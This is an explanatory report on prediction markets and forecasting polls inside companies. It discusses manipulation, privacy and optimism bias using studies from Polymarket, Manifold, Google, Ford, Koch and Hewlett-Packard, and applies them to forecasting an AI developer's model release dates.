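An aligned scheme can be expensive because every employee who could do harm needs her own bonus, whereas Hanson's rule has a fixed maximum loss. Shi and colleagues proved that with n people, an aligned scheme costs in the worst case about n times as much as one that ignores the risk of harm. Employees who own shares or expect a launch bonus already gain from an on-time release, so a company may be paying much of this cost anyway.

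*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) works out scores for a worker and a manager who forecast how long a task will take. If the company rewards only accuracy, the pair can announce 20 days for a ten-day job and then take exactly 20. The paper's scores therefore combine accuracy with a penalty for every day used. For tasks of under 30 days, one such score is 1,000 − 60x + 2xy − y², where y is the forecast and x the actual number of days. Forecasting 10 days and taking 10 scores 500, forecasting 20 and taking 10 scores 400, and forecasting 20 and taking 20 scores 200. Both people receive the score, so the worker benefits from telling the manager what she knows. This suits a small team estimating its own work, but it doesn't collect information from the rest of the company.

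### Manipulation in five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Traders on a public market appear to have changed outcomes to make money. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone with a bet on the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin just before the window ends to push the price above or below where it started.

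After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net order flow on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was nearly four times as large in windows where the contract was close to even, and about a quarter of the price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds. Dai and colleagues examined the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading. When that trading went against a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over two months and broke even in the rest.

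The dollar figure needs some caution, because the manipulators were identified by their profits. Large late trades based on real news could also overturn favourites, although a price that moves on news shouldn't fall back seconds later. In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, and the surge in late trading largely disappeared. The same method identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some drop was likely in any group chosen for its past winnings, but one this large was not.

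The Bitcoin traders were pseudonymous and had a new chance to win every five minutes, whereas an engineer at an AI developer who delays Model X risks her job for a single payout. The developer's contracts more closely resemble the Bitcoin ones when they depend on a narrow margin at one moment, such as whether Model X leads a leaderboard at noon on 30 June, or whether a support agent that has closed 39.6% of tickets by the last afternoon reaches 40%.

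Averaging a leaderboard position over a week would make a last-minute push less effective. For a release date, the organiser could make the payout depend on the length of the delay. If each day late changes the payout on a claim by 1/90 of a point, someone with 433 claims would gain about 5 points from a one-day delay instead of 433. A long delay would still pay well, but it is harder to cause and hide.

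### Why staff may not bet against a launch date

Small prizes discourage sabotage, but they also give employees little reason to report bad news. Suppose the launch contract trades at 0.80 and a safety tester thinks the true chance is 50%. With b at 100, his best honest trade has an expected profit of about 22 points. If points are worth a dollar each, he will stay silent if he expects betting against his manager's date to cost him more than $22. The company could raise the prizes to overcome his fear, but this would also raise the reward for causing a delay.

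*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) describes employees' fear of insulting colleagues or angering management. This fear keeps pessimists out of the market and makes the price too high if others can find out who traded, bad news harms its bearer more than good news does, and the prize doesn't make up for the difference. Managers could adjust the price down, but they would have to guess by how much, since an employee who doesn't trade may just agree with the price.

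Pseudonyms give traders limited protection. With an automated market maker, anyone who watches the price can work out the size and direction of each trade. If only four people saw a failed test and the price drops an hour later, their manager can narrow the likely trader to those four.

Cummings and colleagues therefore designed a betting scheme with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person's contribution. Each employee submits a probability and a wager once instead of trading continuously. Such schemes ordinarily pay people according to how their accuracy compares with the average. Because gains and losses add up to zero, all but one of the bettors could pool their results to work out what the remaining person had won or lost, and from that what she had probably reported.

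The private version replaces each person's accuracy score in that average with a random draw of one of two numbers, weighted so that the draw equals the score on average. Suppose the launch is late and scoring is quadratic. At the privacy setting they discuss as possibly acceptable, an employee who gave an on-time launch a 30% chance draws the higher number 69% of the time. If she had said 90%, she would draw it 36% of the time. Her colleagues see only the combined effect of everyone's draws, so she can plausibly deny having been the pessimist. At this setting, one person's report can change the probability of anything the others observe by a factor of at most about 2.7.

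The scheme cuts expected winnings to about 63% of their usual size, and the organiser breaks even only on average. It hides people's probabilities but not their wagers, so a large wager still shows that someone is confident. Staff would also have to trust the organiser, who receives every report.

Privacy is much harder to protect in a market with continuous trading. The market maker would have to add noise to its prices, and traders can profit from the errors. If noise lifts a price from 0.50 to 0.60, someone who knows that 0.50 is right can sell at the organiser's expense, and do it again after the next error. Cummings and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, an organiser with a fixed maximum loss has to let privacy weaken as people trade. The factor that was 2.7 in the one-off scheme must grow faster than the number of trades, so after a few hundred trades the guarantee would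 give almost no protection. A company worried that employees will keep their views to themselves could instead run a private round of betting every few weeks, although each new round on the same launch reveals a little more about the participants.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Even when traders are honest, a price can change the event it forecasts. Suppose a contract on Model X shipping on time trades at 0.30 in May. The model's managers see the price, move five engineers onto the project and cut a feature, and the model ships on time. The market's Brier score for this contract is (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49, while the official plan scores a perfect 0. Yet the model would probably have shipped late if the managers hadn't seen the price.

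The same thing can happen across a whole record. Ten projects might each trade at 0.30 and have a 30% chance of finishing on time if nobody steps in. If managers ignore the prices, about three finish on time and the expected Brier score is 0.21. If managers respond to the prices by raising each project's chance to 80%, about eight finish on time and the expected score rises to 0.41, which makes the market look almost twice as inaccurate.

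Traders may anticipate the rescue, which makes the price harder to interpret. Suppose everyone knows that managers will step in if the price is below 0.50, and that the project has an 80% chance of success with their help and a 30% chance without it. At a price of 0.30, traders expect a rescue, so they buy. At 0.80, they expect no rescue, so they sell. No price matches the project's chance of success once managers have reacted to it, and trading will tend to keep the price near 0.50. A price there mostly reflects the managers' threshold rather than an even chance of success.

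Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose partner teams commit to Model X if they expect it to ship and drop it if they don't, so its chance of an on-time release is 80% after a forecast of 100%, 20% after a forecast of 0%, and 50% after a forecast of 50%. Only the 50% forecast matches the resulting chance, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.20 expected from either extreme forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that ordinary scoring rules can reward this manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it.

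Managers deciding whether to add five engineers could open two contracts, one on an on-time release if they add them and one on an on-time release if they don't, and cancel the one whose condition isn't met. But the difference between the prices may not equal the effect of adding engineers. Suppose extra staff would raise a troubled project's chance of an on-time release from 20% to 60%, and a healthy project's from 90% to 95%. If managers will add staff only when they find that the project is in trouble, the contract with extra staff should trade at 0.60 and the one without at 0.90, and someone who compared the two would wrongly conclude that adding engineers causes delays.

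Cancelled contracts also leave forecasts untested. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of a firm that asks whether a new electric car will sell and uses the answers to decide whether to build it. If pessimistic reports stop the project, nobody finds out whether the pessimists were right.

Forecasters may also prefer one decision to another. A team that wants the five engineers can profit outside the market by making the project look hopeless without them. Chen, Gao and colleagues note in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* that such motives could make other traders distrust the price. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules meant to keep experts honest even when they care which decision the company takes. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can also push managers towards a bad decision,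 since she does best if they choose whatever is easiest to predict. Cancelling Model X, for example, would make a forecast of "not released by 30 June" certain to come true. Hudson shows in *Joint Scoring Rules* that scoring several forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss, can remove this incentive.

To score an internal market fairly, a company would have to record what managers did in response to each price, and when. If the price of the Model X contract rose from 0.30 in May to 0.80 after managers announced the rescue, both prices may have been accurate at the time. Scoring only the May price would make the market look wrong if the model shipped, and scoring only the final price would leave out the early warning. The company could also pick some low-priced projects at random and not intervene in them, to see how many fail, but few managers would agree to that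 for a product they want to ship.

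## What controlled experiments show about small groups and distorted prices

Experimenters have more freedom than managers to test a market. They can give each trader a known piece of evidence, work out what the group should conclude from all of it, and pay some traders to mislead the others. Very little of this work concerns AI, but it shows how well small groups combine what they know and what happens when someone tries to manipulate the price.

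### Groups of three

Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, asked groups of three Caltech undergraduates to forecast coin flips. In the simple version, the experimenters randomly picked one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that landed heads 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group then forecast another flip. Before seeing any flips, a student should put the chance of heads at 30%. A student who saw three tails should lower that estimate to about 26%, and if all three students each saw three tails, the group's forecast should be about 21%.

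The harder version used three coins in an unknown order, with the results of two of them linked, so there were eight possible outcomes. An AI developer would face the same number if it wanted a probability for every combination of whether Model X will pass its safety tests, ship by 30 June and lead the leaderboard.

Healy and colleagues compared four methods. In a double auction, traders post offers to each other, as in an order book. In a betting pool like those at racetracks, the winners divide the stakes. The third method was Hanson's logarithmic rule, and the fourth was a poll with five rounds. In each round of the poll, participants gave a probability for every outcome, and between rounds they saw the group's average and revised their answers. Everyone in the poll received the same payment, which depended on how well the final average predicted the outcome.

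In the table, the error is the distance between the group's final forecast and the forecast implied by everyone's combined flips, so 0 would be perfect. The last two columns show how often the group did better than the starting odds, which anyone could have worked out from the set-up without seeing any flips.

| Method | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Beat the starting odds, two outcomes | Beat the starting odds, eight outcomes |
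|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 37.5% | 0% |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Hanson's rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 40.6% | 31.3% |

With two outcomes, the poll and the double auction did about equally well. Hanson's rule did worst, though that could be chance (p = 0.09 against the double auction). With eight outcomes, the poll clearly beat the double auction and the betting pool. Hanson's rule also beat the double auction and did not differ significantly from the poll.

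The last two columns show poor results for every method. Most of the time, the groups would have done better to ignore their evidence and report the starting odds. With eight outcomes, the double auction was not more accurate than those odds in any of its 32 rounds.

One reason is that the traders had too many contracts to follow. The chance of three tails was 32% whatever order the coins were in, and the chance of three heads was about 5%. Anyone could have calculated these numbers and profited by correcting the prices, yet the double auction's estimates of them were less accurate than any other method's. Its traders made only 2.6 trades a minute across eight contracts, nearly half of them in the two busiest, compared with 5 a minute in the simple version.

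Bluffing was also more common in the double auction, where 14 traders moved the forecast away from the right answer and later back towards it. Five did so under Hanson's rule and three in the poll, where bluffing would have reduced the bluffer's own payment. The poll also benefited from averaging. With eight outcomes, its last individual answer was worse than average in 21 of 32 rounds, but its averaged forecast was worse than average in only 8. Under Hanson's rule, the last person to trade sets the forecast, so one careless trade can make it inaccurate.

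These results need caution because each number comes from only four groups, which played eight rounds each. The poll and Hanson's rule also had a subsidy of about 26 to 35 cents per person per round, which the double auction lacked. Still, people traded in every round of the double auction, despite the no-trade theorem, so its problem was poor forecasts rather than a lack of trading. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review which found that experimental markets absorb public information much better than private information, which is a problem for a company that wants to use a market to learn what only a few employees know.

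### Paying traders to push the price

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested deliberate price distortion in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). They divided clues about an asset's value among the traders and paid some traders extra if the price was high. The bonus didn't make prices less accurate, because traders without one adjusted the prices at which they would trade to allow for the inflated offers.

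*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which a manipulator can make prices more accurate. If a project lead pushes a price from a correct 0.50 to 0.80, a safety tester who knows it is wrong can expect to profit by pushing it back, though he had nothing to gain while it was correct. The chance of such profits gives people a reason to become informed. But the model assumes that other traders don't know what price the manipulator is aiming for, and that informed traders have enough money to bet against her and are willing to do so.

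Other experiments mostly agree, with one exception. *Information Aggregation in Experimental Asset Markets in the Presence of a Manipulator* (2010) used a robot that bought several shares at the start of each trading period and sold them later. The robot raised the average price only when the asset had its lowest possible value. For a company, the closest parallel is a project in serious trouble, when an inflated price would do the most harm.

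Managers also have to decide how much to trust a price that someone may have manipulated. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders had a stake in what outside observers would forecast and tried to influence them by moving prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. However, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation led managers to make worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. So warning people about manipulation may help traders correct the price while making managers less willing to use it.

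### Random trades on Manifold

Prices on a live site recovered much less well. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, chose 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, with an average of 27 traders each. Many were about politics, wars or AI, but the results combine all topics. They randomly assigned each market to one of three options: buying "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buying "no" until it fell by 5, or doing nothing. They left out any market that would have cost more than $2 in play money to move.

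Just after the trades, the average price in the "yes" group was about 10 points higher than in the "no" group, after adjusting for differences in starting prices. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, still more than half its original size. Rasooly and Rozzi then tried shocks of 4 points in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, at an average cost of about $16 each. Prices again moved part of the way back, but they stayed higher in the "yes" group on every day the researchers measured.

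These findings seem to contradict Hanson, Oprea and Porter's, but the traders in their laboratory allowed for the manipulators' offers, whereas on Manifold a small purchase looked like a bet by somebody with news. Rasooly and Rozzi model this by having a trader who sees the price p revise her estimate from π to λp + (1 − λ)π, where λ is the weight she gives the price. If her estimate was 0.70 and λ is one half, pushing the price from 0.70 to 0.75 raises her estimate to 0.725, so she has less reason to sell. If λ is 1, she believes any price she sees and the distortion stays. Even with λ at 0, only about 40% of the distortion disappeared in their simulation of 11 cautious traders with limited funds.

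The profit from correcting a small distortion is also tiny. If a project lead pushes the price from a correct 0.78 to 0.83 under Hanson's rule with b at 100, she has to stake about 26 points, but her average loss is less than 1 point. A colleague who pushes the price back can expect to gain the same amount, which is hardly worth the effort of trading.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested whether prices became less accurate, while Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether prices stayed where the experimenters had put them. An error of 5 points adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score, so a test of accuracy could easily miss it even though it can change a decision. In the earlier example of the launch event, the planners should move the date if the chance of an on-time release is below 0.80. If the lead pushes the price to 0.83 and they keep the date as a result, the expected cost is $220,000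 instead of $200,000.

Some Manifold markets recovered faster than others:

| Feature of the market | Distortion gone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question listed on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, and the one for total volume could easily be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so popular markets may have recovered faster for other reasons. But the pattern fits their model. More traders have more money to correct a price, and a forecast on Metaculus gives them another estimate to compare with the price.

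An AI developer's internal market would lack most of these advantages. A company with 30 active traders and a dozen contracts may have only a handful of people following each one. A distorted price could also persist through quiet periods like those in Microsoft's markets. A contract on a public leaderboard might have a counterpart on Metaculus or Polymarket, but one on an unannounced model would not. The official schedule provides a partly independent check on the price, but it comes from the people most likely to want a high price.

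Some employees have an advantage over Manifold's traders because they have seen the test results and don't need to learn from the price. Employees may also suspect that a project lead is too optimistic, which would make them more like the laboratory traders. The organiser could help by publishing the results of a regular staff poll next to the price, so that traders can compare the two.

### Markets against combined forecasts

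A poll may also be good enough to replace the market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper by Atanasov and others, reports a test with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The organisers randomly assigned people to double-auction markets or to polls, which they answered alone or in teams. The teams had up to 15 members, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers, but team polls were more accurate than the markets once the researchers combined the answers statistically.

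The combination has three parts. Recent forecasts count for more than old ones, and people with good records count for more than people with bad ones. The researchers then adjust the resulting average, usually by pushing it towards 0 or 1. Here is an invented example for the on-time release of Model X:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Weight for record | Weight for recency | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
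| Safety tester | 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Engineer | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product manager, a month ago | 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The simple average is 0.68. The weighted average is (2 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40) / 3.5, or 0.77. A common way to move an average p away from 0.5 is to replace it with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1. Applying this to the weighted average with a = 1.5 gives a final forecast of 0.86.

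The last step makes sense when people hold different evidence. In the earlier example, the three employees with independent evidence would give an average of 70%, and setting a to 3 turns that into the correct 93%. If they had all read the same report, a should be 1. The tournament could tune its method on many resolved questions, but a company with only ten would largely be guessing the value of a, and a bad guess could make the poll less accurate than a plain average.

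Polls had their biggest advantage over markets early in long-running questions, which matters for release dates because managers need those forecasts months ahead. The double auction may have been part of the markets' problem. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, compared it with Hanson's rule in an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Hanson's rule was more accurate, especially when a question had few traders or had just opened. This is much stronger evidence than the poor result for Hanson's rule in the two-outcome coin experiment, which came from four groups of three.

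Atanasov and colleagues found that team polls and markets using Hanson's rule were statistically tied. Who took part mattered much more. In both systems, small crowds of elite forecasters, chosen from the top 2% in earlier seasons, beat ordinary crowds three times their size. Markets and polls were equally good at identifying these elite forecasters. Below the top 2%, however, rankings by market earnings were less consistent from season to season than rankings by Brier score, since one large lucky bet can put a trader near the top.

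A developer would struggle to copy the tournament's method, which selected an elite from thousands of people who had answered hundreds of questions. The top 2% of a company with 500 employees is 10 people, and after a few quarters the company couldn't tell whether they were skilled or lucky. Those 10 might also not include the one engineer who has seen the latest training run.

A company that can afford to run both a market and a poll has little reason to choose between them. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that prices combined with people's stated probabilities were significantly more accurate than prices alone. A company could collect those probabilities in its internal market by asking each trader for one before she places a bet.

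### What paid strangers leave out

The Caltech students had nothing to fear from giving a pessimistic forecast. On a real project, fear of contradicting the boss could distort a poll as well as a market, and the statistical combination could make the error larger. Suppose the honest average is 0.50 but fear raises it to 0.65. Pushing that average outwards with a = 1.5 gives 0.72, which is even further from 0.50.

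These experiments also did not involve information that participants had to keep confidential. Tournament teams could discuss anything they found, but an engineer who knows about a failed test of a dangerous capability may not be allowed to tell the other traders.

The participants also couldn't affect what they were forecasting. The students couldn't change how a coin landed, and the laboratory manipulators could move the price but not the asset's value. But in an internal market, a project lead who has pushed up the price of an on-time release can still win her bet by shipping a model that isn't ready.

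## How accurate company markets have been on sales, deadlines and launches

Employees who trade in a company market know the people whose projects they are betting on, and some can change the result. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the largest published study of such markets, covers Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials company, Firm X. The markets beat expert forecasts at all three firms, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Their 2013 working paper of the same title gives fuller figures and identifies Firm X as Koch Industries.

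None of these markets covered an AI developer's models, and the comparison with experts covered only sales, user numbers and economic statistics. Google's markets on project deadlines most resemble a market on a model's release date. Their forecasts were far too optimistic, and there were no expert forecasts to compare them with.

### The markets at Google, Ford and Koch

| | Google | Ford | Koch (Firm X) |
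|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Who could trade | All staff | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
| Reward | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Raffle of several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

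Google's markets were mostly about its quarterly goals, such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a product would launch on time. About 20% of the questions were about demand, 15% deadlines and 10% product quality, and a third were for fun. The markets covered over 60% of the company-wide goals. Google left out projects that were too secret for a market open to everyone, and goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI developer would probably have to leave out its most important model for the same reasons.

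Ford ran markets on weekly sales of six vehicle lines and on whether proposed features would appeal to a focus group. Koch ran markets on things outside the company, such as unemployment and the price of spandex in China. Ford and Koch used an automated market maker with Hanson's rule, while Google's traders posted offers to each other.

The number of traders can overstate how many people set the price. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) reports that one Google employee wrote a trading program that took part in about half of all trades. At Koch, the average participant made 220 trades over almost five years, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford.

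### How the markets compared with experts

Ford already had experts who forecast its weekly sales 11 days before each week began. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before the experts issued theirs.

Google and Koch had no formal forecasts of the outcomes their markets covered, so the comparison used the forecasts implied by how the firms wrote the questions. For a question about Gmail users, the organisers asked Gmail's product manager to divide the possible numbers into five ranges that seemed equally likely. This implies a 20% chance for each range and a median near the middle of the third. Koch did the same for some questions, and for others it picked a single threshold that the figure seemed equally likely to land above or below. The market forecasts for both firms came from the first 24 hours of trading.

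| Forecast | Size of the comparison | Market's mean squared error, as a share of the expert's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford vehicle sales | 6 vehicle lines over 13 weeks | 74% | 0.104 |
| Google demand | 52 markets | 73% | 0.00004 |
| Koch economic figures, in ranges | 185 markets | 92% | 0.002 |
| Koch economic figures, above or below a threshold | 296 markets | 91% | 0.002 |

This measure squares each error, so the improvement looks larger than it would seem to a planner. At Ford, the typical error fell by about 14%, so if the experts were usually wrong by 1,000 vehicles, the market would be wrong by about 860. At Koch, the typical error fell by only 4% or 5%.

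Ford is the hardest test, because its experts' forecasts guided production and parts orders, but its result is also the least certain. If the market and the experts were equally accurate, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. The experts' forecasts also contained information that the market's lacked. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated the best weight for each forecast, the market got 0.67 and the experts 0.38, so Ford would have done best to use both.

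The experts at Google and Koch were easier to beat than Ford's. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that these experts may have put less effort into setting ranges than Ford's staff put into a sales forecast. Traders at Google and Koch could also see the ranges, so they only had to improve on the expert's opinion, and they had up to a day of extra news. Most of Ford's traders couldn't see the official forecast.

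The study doesn't compare the markets with a staff poll. The methods that company markets beat are also old now. Yagudin and colleagues argue that sales and scheduling tools have improved a lot since then, so a market today would have better methods to beat.

### How optimistic Google's traders were

Cowgill and colleagues found that in Google's two-outcome markets where one outcome was clearly better for the company, that outcome traded at an average price of 0.46 but happened only 20% of the time. These averages count every trade equally, so markets with more trades affect them more. The bias depended heavily on the topic. The table uses estimates from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

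| Topic | Markets | Overpricing of the best outcome for Google | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project deadlines | 38 | 24 points | 11 to 37 |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points | −8 to 25 |
| Demand | 51 | 4 points | −5 to 13 |
| Outside news | 42 | −11 points | −21 to −1 |

Traders were most optimistic about whether projects would finish on time, which Google's own staff controlled. They were slightly too pessimistic about outside news.

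The traders' beliefs could have been reasonable if Google had a run of bad luck, but Cowgill and colleagues doubt that it did. They point out that Google's share price more than tripled during the period. Most of the rise came in 2005, when the markets were most optimistic. This is decent evidence against bad luck, although a company can grow quickly while its software ships late.

Some of the optimism seems to come from traders' mood. After Google's shares rose 2% in a day, traders overpriced good outcomes by about 4 more points, and the effect was gone a day later. A rise in the share price is unlikely to help a project finish on time, and real news about the project would have moved its price for longer.

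New hires also traded more optimistically than other employees, especially on demand and deadlines. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken goals for forecasts. Google officially advised setting goals that teams would meet about 65% of the time, so a newcomer who treated them as forecasts would often be too optimistic.

Project members and their friends, who made about 10% of the trades, tended to bet on good outcomes. They may have wanted to make their projects look good to management, or they may have believed in their own work. Career concerns could also have kept pessimists out of the market. The trading data can't show which explanation is right, but the price could be too optimistic under any of them.

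### Smaller biases, and colleagues who sit together

Google's traders preferred betting on events to betting against them. To bet against an outcome, a trader had to buy a full set of claims, one for each outcome, and sell the one she thought was overpriced. The average claim traded 1.5 points above what it eventually paid. Cowgill and colleagues found 1,747 moments when a trader could have made a guaranteed profit by buying a full set and selling every claim in it, compared with 495 when the reverse trade would have worked. These opportunities typically lasted about two minutes. For a simple question about a deadline, this bias is tiny compared with the optimism bias.

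Traders also expected too few surprises. In markets with five ranges, the middle range traded at 0.30 but paid off only 18% of the time. If staff at an AI developer traded ranges for a benchmark score in the same way, they would underestimate the chance of a very low or very high score.

Google employees who sat near each other made similar bets. If a colleague 10 feet away had already bet on an outcome, a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. Employees on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than employees in different cities. Google moved people between desks about every 90 days, which let Cowgill and colleagues check whether it had simply seated like-minded people together. Traders' bets matched those of people they had sat near three months earlier, but not those of people they would sit near three months later. Neighbours had therefore probably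 influenced each other, so 30 traders may hold far fewer than 30 independent opinions, and the same evidence can affect the price more than once.

### Whether the biases shrank

Overall optimism in Google's markets was 21 points in 2005, 3 points in 2006 and 9 points in 2007, and the last two figures could both be due to chance. Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted a straight-line trend and concluded that the bias had essentially disappeared by the end. The tendency to overprice favourites also faded.

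Traders seem to have improved as a group partly because the weaker ones left. Only 36% of Google's traders came back the next quarter, and those who had done well were more likely to return. Traders with better past results also tended to bet against the optimism. Google nearly doubled its workforce in 2006, so a market can apparently become less optimistic even while the company is hiring heavily.

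But this trend combines all of Google's topics, and the 38 deadline markets averaged fewer than four a quarter. An AI developer that releases a few models a year would give its traders much less practice.

More trading within a market at Google didn't remove the optimistic bias either. Optimism was close to zero in the first five trades and reached 16 points between the 101st and 200th. Only 46 of the 157 markets in this analysis had that many trades, and those may have been the ones staff were most excited about.

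Koch's markets were the best calibrated of the three. Cowgill and Zitzewitz link this to the traders' long experience, but the markets were already well calibrated when they opened. A simpler explanation is that Koch's employees had no control over oil prices or unemployment and little reason to flatter anyone. For some questions, such as the level of the Dow Jones index, traders could also copy prices from existing futures markets.

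Ford's markets on new car features did much worse. Traders bet on whether a feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group at a given price. Features trading at 0.50 succeeded only about a quarter of the time. The overpricing remained after a hundred trades, so it doesn't seem to have come only from the starting price, which was 0.50 for all 48 contracts. Features that divided Ford's employees seem never to have appealed to the focus groups. The data cover only the first 15 days, before Ford changed how the contracts paid out, so the traders may not have had time to learn. Ford later said it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner based on trading in these markets.

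### What the same optimism would do to a release date

This example is an inference that applies Google's figures from 2005 to 2007 to an invented AI release. If the contract "Model X is available through the public API by 30 June" trades at 0.70, and the staff are as optimistic about deadlines as Google's were, subtracting 24 points gives a probability of 0.46, with a confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.59.

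One way to correct a price is to reduce its odds, because subtracting a fixed number of points would turn a low price such as 0.15 into a negative probability. In Google's two-outcome markets, the average price of 0.46 implied odds of about 0.84 to 1, while the actual success rate of 20% corresponds to about 0.25 to 1, or about 30% of the implied odds. The same reduction takes a price of 0.70 from odds of 2.33 to 1 to about 0.70 to 1, a probability of 0.41.

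| Market price | After subtracting 24 points | After multiplying the odds by 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | Below 0 | 0.05 |

In the earlier launch event example, the planners should move the date if the chance of an on-time release is below 0.80. At a market price of 0.90, they would keep the date if they trusted the market, but both corrections put the chance below 0.80. At 0.95, only one correction does, and Google's data can't be used to determine which is right for another company.

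The correction also changes the forecast date. In the earlier example with monthly contracts, prices of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70 for release by the end of January, February and March gave a median release date of about 10 March. Reducing the odds lowers these prices to 0.05, 0.17 and 0.41. Because the March price is now below 0.50, the median moves to April or later.

These corrections are probably too large for a market whose traders have learned from past mistakes, because so much of Google's optimism came in the first year. A developer should estimate the bias from its own deadlines, but collecting enough results takes time. If ten deadlines each trade at 0.70 in a perfectly calibrated market, the company would meet seven on average, but meeting only five would not be unusual, so ten results would often be too few to distinguish Google's level of optimism from bad luck.

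Google's deadline prices were generally too optimistic, but a claim priced 10 points higher came true about 7.5 points more often. A manager at an AI developer could therefore use a similar market to see which of several projects is most likely to be late, even if she didn't believe the individual probabilities.

### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard and Intel

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 much smaller markets that Hewlett-Packard tested between 1996 and 1999, each with 7 to 26 active traders. Most forecast a product's monthly sales three months ahead. The organisers chose employees from marketing and finance who knew different things about customers and prices, and added about five people from the company's laboratories to increase trading. Each market lasted a week and opened only at lunchtime and outside working hours.

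Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the 12 events, and the market came closer than the forecast in six of those eight. The table uses average prices from the last half of the trades.

| Product and date of the market | Official forecast's error | Market's error |
|---|---|---|
| A, November 1996 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| B, January 1997 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| C, May 1997 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| D, May 1997 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
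| B, May 1997 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| C, June 1997 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| D, June 1997 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| E, June 1997 | 28.3% | 24.9% |
| Average | 22.0% | 19.8% |

The market beat the official forecast six times out of eight, but it reduced the average error only from 22.0% to 19.8%, and two of the six wins were by just half a percentage point. Whenever the official forecast was wrong by more than 25%, the market was wrong by at least 24%, so the traders mostly shared the company's big mistakes.

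The market did better at showing which way the official forecast was wrong. In all eight cases, traders put more than half of the probability on the side of the official forecast where sales ended up. For product C in June 1997, the official forecast was 2,084 units and the market's was 1,861. Sales were 2,002, which was below the official forecast, as traders had expected, but above the market's.

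The official forecast was an imperfect benchmark. Hewlett-Packard also used it to set quotas and pay, so it was partly a target. Chen and Plott also report anecdotal evidence that the company used the markets' results when preparing some official forecasts, which would make the two look more alike. They tested whether the prices were well calibrated and found no sign that they weren't, but 12 outcomes are too few to reveal anything but severe miscalibration.

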